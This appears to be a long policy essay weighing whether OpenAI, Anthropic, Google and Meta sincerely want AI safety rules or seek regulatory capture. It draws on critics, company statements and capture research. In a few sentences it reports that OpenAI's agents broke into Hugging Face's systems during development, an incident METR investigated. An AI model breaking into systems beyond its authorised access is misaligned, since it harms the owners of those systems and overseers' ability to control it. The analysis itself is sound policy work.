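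OpenAI has offered a definite alternative to state regulation. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for federal testing on the grounds that no state can match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. The proposal names CAISI as the agency to do the testing and imposes a duty on developers. But some of its terms are loose. The Institute for Security and Technology compared the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's blueprint with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, nobody had settled which incidents count as "critical".

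OpenAI has also accepted some disadvantages. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and agreed to publish its perplexity figures although rivals could learn from them, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Lehane asked for a law requiring developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

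These are better evidence of sincerity than any speech, but they came after embarrassing incidents, when a purely commercial company might also have paused to avoid lawsuits or harsher laws. Altman wrote that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me". His earlier statements make that believable, but he risked little by saying it. Up to early 2026, the company's view of regulation seems to have depended on its circumstances. Its conduct since August is more consistent with real alarm, but a costly commitment made in a quiet period would be stronger evidence than another one made after an incident.

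### Anthropic

Anthropic did not follow the Trump administration in 2025 when it tried to remove obstacles to AI. The company backed state transparency laws, and Amodei publicly fought an attempt that year to block state rules without passing a federal one. His reason for holding back earlier was that nobody knew what form the risks would take. In June 2026 he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding rules, which is consistent with the original objection having been sincere. But Anthropic itself decided when the objection had been met, so it could have chosen the moment that suited it.

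OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that states should not regulate frontier models, an objection California's legislators could not resolve by amending the bill. Anthropic's objections softened after legislators made some of the changes it wanted.

Anthropic's political spending matches its public statements. It has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state ones. The Public First network spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, including $15 million on behalf of Bores, according to NDTV Profit. The network also helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, to the House of Representatives. This spending is good evidence that Anthropic wants the laws it asks for, but contributions to candidates are not evidence of what its lobbyists say about the wording of a bill.

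Anthropic has made sacrifices that no law required. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pause because Anthropic, having had no incident, had less need to repair its reputation.

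But Anthropic benefits more from such steps than most companies would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. He describes this as a way to push competitors towards safety, and it may well be one. But acting responsibly also helps Anthropic hire and sell, so a self-interested company with the same reputation would find many of the same steps worthwhile.

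The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price either. The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei and OpenAI published their competing essays, though share prices move for many reasons. It had also released two new frontier models that month, so it was still selling new products while it put off training the next one.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. He gives two examples of its practice not matching its promises. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's but has not given them all of it, partly to protect its intellectual property. It also wrote a compliance document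 for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that it will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". The second example is weaker evidence than the first, because companies often keep a legal minimum separate from stricter internal rules.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down in September. A company in the lead loses less from a slower race than one trying to catch up, so the proposal is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been from a company in third place. Anthropic's support for state rules and continued liability is harder to explain by profit, since both add to its legal exposure.

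The evidence as a whole favours the view that concern about safety moves Anthropic's position, while commercial interest affects how far it moves. It is less informative about motivated reasoning. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would make that judgment have careers and fortunes that depend on the opposite conclusion. The promise would be more convincing if the company named in advance the test results that would change its mind.

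### Google and Meta

The case for Google's sincerity depends mostly on the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026, since the company had earlier preferred existing agencies and opposed SB 1047. His plan was a concrete alternative that went further than OpenAI's because a model would eventually have to pass tests before release.

The proposal also fits Google's earlier preferences better than it first appears to. A laboratory might expect more influence over an expert body that the laboratories fund than over a new government agency. The binding stage had no set date and would begin only once the tests had proved reliable, so Google could endorse it in 2026 without giving up much. On the other hand, officials had left Google's models alone, so Hassabis had less reason than Altman or Amodei to want to escape control without written rules. Google's conduct when Congress drafts the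 binding stage will be better evidence of its sincerity than the proposal is.

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of review since 2024, before and after the change of government and through the alarms of 2026. Its commercial interest in publishing open-weight models has been just as steady, so its consistency doesn't count in its favour as it usually would. A self-interested company in Meta's position would oppose licensing with a probability of 0.9 or more, so by the earlier calculation its opposition is no evidence of sincerity. It is barely any evidence of insincerity either, since it lowers the estimated probability that Meta is sincere only from 50 to 44 percent.

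Other companies have offered Meta part of what open-weight developers want. Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". But an exemption for open models would not remove Meta's objection, because the company objects to any delay. The open-weight letter that it joined cites outside scrutiny of published models, which is a real benefit but not a rule that legislators could adopt in place of review. A better test of Meta's sincerity would be whether it accepted a review short enough to overlap with its own testing, because such a review would add little delay.

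### Whether motive matters

There is a reasonable case for ignoring motive altogether, because an objection can be sound whoever makes it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. OpenAI's warning that early-stage teams cannot absorb compliance costs was true or false regardless of why OpenAI gave it.

A legislator can also assess Meta's argument about delay without knowing Meta's motives. A month's review before each release would shorten a four-month lead by about one month, and only once. Requiring approval before training could use up the whole lead, because the delays can accumulate from one model to the next. Meta's objection is therefore weak against a short review before release and much stronger against approval before training.

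A company's motive matters more when outsiders cannot check its claims. A developer knows how its unreleased models behave, how much a delay would cost it and how long its tests take. When it tells a legislator that a 30-day review is unworkable, the legislator has to rely partly on its word, and should give that word less weight if the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Embedded evaluators and independent audits reduce the problem by letting outsiders check such claims.

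A company with a stake in the outcome also chooses which true things to mention. The open-weight letter correctly points out that outside researchers can find the flaws in a published model, but it is also true that nobody can recall the model once those flaws are known. Someone who judges only the arguments a company presents could be misled even if all of them are true. To avoid this, a person can look for arguments the company left out, and knowing the company's interest helps in guessing what they might be.

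Motive also helps to predict what a company will do after a bill passes, when officials write the detailed rules and few voters are watching. A company that supported regulation only for the credit has little reason to help make it work. A sincere company is more likely to help, but its sincerity does not settle who should have the power to regulate. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, yet he still rejects letting the industry police itself. A sincere executive can be mistaken, and shareholders can replace him. Amodei made a similar point in November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

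## Whether calls for AI safety rules are regulatory capture

A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still want a law that shuts out its competitors. Critics of the AI companies often go further and say the companies talk about danger mainly to get such a law.

### The accusation and the replies

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs start-ups as well as OpenAI, made the accusation of regulatory capture in June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and held back start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen had money at stake too, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues list him in *How Do AI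 Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* among the business figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

Yandle applied the theory to Altman in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (Reason, 2024). He wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic", but that a sheltered market could give OpenAI a head start in setting the standards for everyone else. He worried most about continual meetings between regulators, companies and campaigners. In a regulatory "sandbox", where companies try out products with officials and advisers, each company could learn what its competitors were developing. Yandle feared that the companies would then behave like a cartel and have less reason to innovate.

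In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The journalist Albergotti (2025), who reported the quarrel in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides sincerely disagree about what the technology will become.

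In August 2026, Sacks criticised Hassabis's proposed standards body. Freedom Bunker, a website sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him as calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture".

Amodei replied to the general charge that month in a post on X, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei called equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world". He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect weak people better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones.

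His autumn essays drew new accusations. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October, argued that his plan would let the leading companies form a cartel, and suggested that open-source developers might be the real target. It also objected that the outside evaluators he favoured had ties to Anthropic. On December 1 Hot Air, a conservative website, added that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made its insiders very rich.

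These critics claim that the companies invented the risks, that they want profit, and that the rules would protect them from competition. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

### Whether the companies invented the risks

In May 2025 Sacks called mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker, but complained that Anthropic had hyped them beyond the evidence. At that point, he disagreed with Anthropic about how large and how near the dangers were.

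Since then the administration that Sacks advises has treated AI as a danger to computer security, most plainly when it restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. The American Conservative accepts that a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and uses the attack to argue for open models. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open model because the safeguards on Anthropic's models stopped them from helping.

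These events are strong evidence that AI can be dangerous to computer security, but much weaker evidence of the other dangers the companies base their case on, biological weapons and a permanent loss of control. On jobs, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that one Stanford paper found a 16 percent fall in employment among entry-level workers in exposed occupations, while several later studies found smaller effects or none. But the proposed safety tests would not cover job losses.

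According to his November essay, Amodei also began working on AI risks in 2016, long before he and his colleagues started Anthropic. So he could not have invented his concern to protect the company, though he could still exaggerate it now.

Axios predicted in June 2026 that some people would see Amodei's frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Baker instead complained that the warnings had turned the public against AI and stirred up opposition to data centres, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Both could be true if the warnings hurt the whole industry but also persuade some customers that Anthropic is the careful supplier. That would give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, but the danger could still be real.

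### Whether profit is the motive

The best evidence for a profit motive is that each company's position roughly matched the way it made money. OpenAI proposed licences in 2023, when it led the market. The strongest proposals of 2026 came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to closed models, while Meta, which had published its models, opposed review.

The American Conservative offers a more specific theory, that the leaders want to spend less on competing with each other. In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn $15 billion a year before training costs, and each spends $10 billion on training to keep up with the other. If a law limits both to $6 billion, each keeps the same customers and makes $4 billion more, even if no newcomers are shut out.

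The truce would work only if no outsider could outspend and overtake them both. Amodei says he wants to slow the very best models while leaving companies that are catching up alone, which would let rivals close the gap. His November plan is also a poor way to save money because, by Hot Air's own summary, he prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards to capping computing power. A company could keep spending heavily as long as its safeguards kept up.

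The theory also fits some companies better than others. The American Conservative cites growing losses at OpenAI and continued ones at Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter, according to Kahn's August newsletter, so it had less need of a truce to become profitable.

A more worrying part of Amodei's plan is the "narrow waiver" from antitrust law that he wants for some conversations about safety. The American Conservative compares it to the plan of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Great Depression that companies form trade associations to keep prices up. Amodei's waiver would not cover prices. But competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop their models could easily start discussing when to release them, so legislators would have reason to insist on official observers and published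 minutes.

Critics also see a motive in Anthropic's share offering. New shareholders give a company a reason to want higher profits, but they also make it expensive to delay a model. Anthropic postponed training its next model that same month. Hot Air quotes an X user who claimed that Anthropic had merely missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The post offered no evidence, and the claim can't be checked without the original schedule.

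Most leading companies spent years fighting rules lighter than licensing, which counts against the idea that they call for safety rules simply to profit. Amodei wrote in August that six months earlier most of the industry had wanted Congress to override all state regulation with no apparent federal alternative. He runs a rival company, but OpenAI's public statements from late 2025 largely support his description.

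People with no stake in the companies have also asked for strict rules. The blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which would destroy much of what Anthropic's investors have paid for.

These advocates make it hard to believe that the companies manufactured the whole AI safety movement. But the companies could still be seeking rules that protect them, because in Yandle's theory the coalition includes sincere campaigners. R Street accuses nobody of bad faith and calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere", but it argues that the resulting rules would favour large firms just as if those firms had lobbied for them directly.

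The timing weakens R Street's argument that the companies seek protection because competition is fierce. R Street cites five or six companies trading the lead, another ten close behind and quality-adjusted prices down about 80 percent since 2023. But competition was already fierce in 2024 and 2025, when most of the leaders were trying to stop new rules.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

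Whether calls for AI safety rules are regulatory capture depends on details missing from both sides' slogans. Amodei points to the exemptions for smaller companies in the California bills and says Anthropic objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks replied to the November essay by asking whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for".

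Hot Air complains that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations. Today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the state laws in California and New York start at 10^26. A rule that used only the bill's definition would cover companies far behind the leaders.

Anthropic's June framework used the same figure but exempted companies below certain levels of revenue and research spending. If the sample bill kept that exemption, it would not cover a start-up that crossed the computing threshold. Without the exemption, Sacks would have a strong case and Amodei's description of his own policy would be wrong.

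Rules for open-weight models are harder to judge. Amodei says he supports the government's reported plan to test frontier models before release, and to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier. Such a rule would exempt most open models but cover the ones that could take the most business from Anthropic. Someone worried only about safety would also want those models tested, since nobody can recall a published model. One way to tell a safety rule from a barrier to competition is to check whether open and closed models with the same abilities face the same test and deadline. A requirement to monitor every user would fail this comparison, because developers of open models cannot meet it.

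Competition from Chinese developers weakens the case that Anthropic would gain from Amodei's proposed law. Hot Air argues that the law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese companies published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, some up to 30 times cheaper to use. It also accuses him of trying to force foreign models out of the market, but the law would need another provision to do that, such as a ban on American companies using untested models.

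#### The evaluators

The American Conservative reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

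An evaluator with such ties could go easy on Anthropic, which would make the rule too weak, or be hard on its competitors, which would make the rule a barrier for them. The critics need to say which they expect. The Accenture contract mainly raises the risk of leniency, because a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has reason to keep that client happy.

Amodei's plan, modelled on bank supervisors, would let evaluators come from the government or from private organisations that the government licensed. Anthropic would no longer have the final say over who evaluates it, though a government short of experts might still license the organisations that Anthropic already uses. Congress could bar evaluators with financial or family ties to any company they examine, and pay them from a fund instead of letting each company hire its own. If Anthropic opposed those safeguards, the critics'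 suspicion would seem much more justified.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, who modelled how an impartial drug regulator can favour large firms, thought scholars were too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), he and David Moss set a more demanding standard. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

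Wei and colleagues adapted this work into a shorter definition, in which capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company has not captured legislators if it persuades them to pass a good law or if its lobbying fails.

The charge against Anthropic does not yet meet either standard, mainly because Congress has not adopted its proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside the company as chilly. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. For now, a critic can allege only an attempt at capture, and would need evidence of what Anthropic intended.

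The same caution applies to the claim that the industry captured policy by defeating SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the veto, but an accuser would still have to show that the bill would have served the public and that lobbying caused the veto. People who wanted AI to be safe disagreed about whether the bill was good.

### Research on rules that are too weak

The accusations against Amodei all concern rules that are too strict. Carpenter used the term "corrosive capture" for the reverse, when an industry makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires. The two main studies of industry influence on AI policy are mostly about corrosive capture.

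Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold for advanced ones.

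Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using policy to limit competition, and two of the experts in those interviews doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them. The other said regulatory barriers to entry made little difference when a training run cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, which would force competitors to take on costs the large companies had already paid.

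The staffer's suggestion fits Anthropic in 2026 quite well, since Amodei says his company already follows much of what he wants Congress to require. The doubt about commercial motives has become much less convincing, because by late 2026 Anthropic was earning billions of dollars a quarter and had a great deal to protect. The interviews are a good record of what informed people feared in early 2024, but they cannot show what the companies wanted two years later.

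The experts also described how companies influence policy, naming agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. One example was the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate is still going on.

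The larger study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and officials who move into industry jobs. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

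Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Many of its 249 instances involved companies disregarding existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, or interpreting them in their own favour. Breaking a law may be worse than lobbying against it, but it is not capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because the company has not changed the policy.

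The counts also depend heavily on judgment. Before the two readers discussed their differences and agreed on a final list, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four policy events between October 2023 and March 2025, so they do not cover the proposals of 2026.

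None of the study's 27 mechanisms is a request for strict rules that would keep competitors out. The readers could have recorded such a request only under a broader heading, such as lobbying or standard-setting by a consortium. The study is therefore useful evidence that companies pushed for lighter regulation up to early 2025, but it could not have shown that capture through strict rules was rare.

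Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) raises the concern about strict rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three features that make AI especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. An official who cannot test a model has to ask its developer what a reasonable test is. The developer could propose an easy test to avoid a burden, or an expensive one that only its own staff know how to run.

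Metcalf's worry and the findings on weak rules are compatible, because in both cases officials depend on the industry for information. A government with its own testers and computing power would be harder to capture in either direction, which is a reason to fund a competent public agency whatever one thinks of Amodei.

### What each explanation predicts

Companies might be seeking a barrier to entry, trying to keep the rules weak, or acting on real concern. The table compares what the companies did with what one would expect from each motive.

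| Explanation | Expected before mid-2026 | Expected after mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by entry barrier | Leading companies ask for licences that burden smaller rivals | They ask for low thresholds, and for strict rules on open-weight models |
| Capture by weak rules | They fight binding rules and ask Congress to override state laws | They accept rules that change little, and offer them in place of stricter ones |
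| Sincere concern about AI risks | They support rules that match the danger they describe, even at some cost | They accept limits on their own models as the evidence of danger grows |
| **What happened** | OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic gave it cautious support, then backed state transparency laws. | OpenAI asked for tests without a power to block. Anthropic and Hassabis wanted such a power. All three wanted to exempt small companies. Meta still opposed review. |

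A desire for an entry barrier plausibly explains OpenAI's position in 2023 but poorly explains its conduct from 2024 until June 2026, which fits a preference for weak rules better. Even its June proposal fits that preference, because it would have replaced state laws with federal tests that could not stop a release. OpenAI moved away from this pattern in August and September, when it asked California for a stricter law and backed state action until Congress passed its own law.

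Anthropic's record is most consistent with sincere concern, since it backed rules that would bind its own models. Of the details, the reported 10^25 threshold most suggests an entry barrier, so the exact wording of the sample bill matters a great deal.

Google's position resembled OpenAI's before 2026 and Anthropic's afterwards. Meta's steady opposition could equally reflect a wish for weak rules or an honest objection to review. No single explanation covers the whole industry, so any general claim that AI companies do or do not want regulatory capture will be wrong about some of them.

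### Why earlier opposition does not clear the 2026 proposals

Defenders of the companies can fairly ask why anyone seeking a barrier to entry would have spent 2024 and 2025 fighting regulation. That is a good reply to critics who say the companies wanted capture all along, but a much weaker one to a critic of one particular proposal from 2026.

SB 1047 would have given the leading AI companies little protection from competition, because it did not cover most of their rivals and did not require anyone to wait for permission. When OpenAI opposed the bill, it was therefore not turning down a barrier that would have helped it.

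A company that cares only about profit can also come to support a licence it once opposed. Suppose a licence costs a leading developer $300 million a year and would recover half the profit the developer loses to cheaper rivals. If the rivals take $100 million a year, the licence recovers $50 million and the developer opposes it. If they later take $1 billion a year, the licence recovers $500 million and the developer supports it. Open-weight models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, so a company's interests could have changed in this way.

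One company's opposition to rules is also weak evidence about another's proposals. Meta's lobbying, for example, does little to defend Amodei, whose company competes with Meta.

A company might also propose a moderate law to head off a stricter one, which R Street lists among the reasons firms try to influence regulation. With Democrats about to take over Congress and a ban on superintelligence already proposed, this motive would explain the timing of the November essays from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Amodei had made his main request in June, when Republicans held Congress and were not planning a stricter law.

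### Why a profitable rule can still be a good one

Proving that Anthropic would profit from its proposals would not show that Congress should reject them. Kahn uses restaurants as an example. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the rules. The comparison favors Anthropic's case, though, because it is much cheaper to open a restaurant than to enter the frontier AI market.

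The public has to compare the harm a rule prevents with what the rule costs. Suppose mandatory testing prevents accidents that would cost the public an average of $5 billion a year, but adds $1 billion a year to what customers pay for AI. The tests cost $400 million, and the other $600 million is extra profit for the leading developers. The rule leaves the public $4 billion a year better off, though a version that achieved the same safety and left the $600 million with customers would be better still. If the tests prevented only $500 million of harm, customers would pay twice what the rule was worth to them, and the developers would still make the extra $600 million.

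Carpenter and Moss similarly distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would do better without it. The sensible response to weak capture is to repair the rule. Critics who conclude from a barrier to entry that there should be no testing are assuming that the capture is strong. They would need to show this by arguing that the risks are small.

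Safety rules can also raise profits without hurting anybody. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable safety standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation would, because each can rely on the other to meet its standard.

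A simpler invented example with two firms has the same logic. If either firm spends $4 million on safety, customers trust the product more and each firm earns an extra $3 million. A firm that spends alone loses $1 million, so neither does. If a law makes both spend, each earns an extra $6 million and ends up $2 million better off, and customers get a safer product. Both firms would lobby for that law out of self-interest, and nobody would have a reason to object.

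Laufer and colleagues also found that weak standards placed only on the specialist firms can backfire. This is a reason for caution about rules that cover the uses of AI but not the developers of the underlying models, an approach IBM recommended to Congress in 2023. A company can therefore harm the public by securing a rule that is too light or that puts the duty on someone else, and critics who look only for barriers to entry would miss that harm.

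R Street would rather leave the matter to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standards organisations. It argues that they understand the technology better than legislators do and that competition among them makes capture less likely. This works best where the customer bears the harm, since a hospital will not keep buying an AI system that misreads its scans. But the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer, and an insurer competing for the developer's business has little reason to protect them. Private standards also face the accusation of capture, as Birhane and colleagues list standard-setting by industry consortia among the ways it happens.
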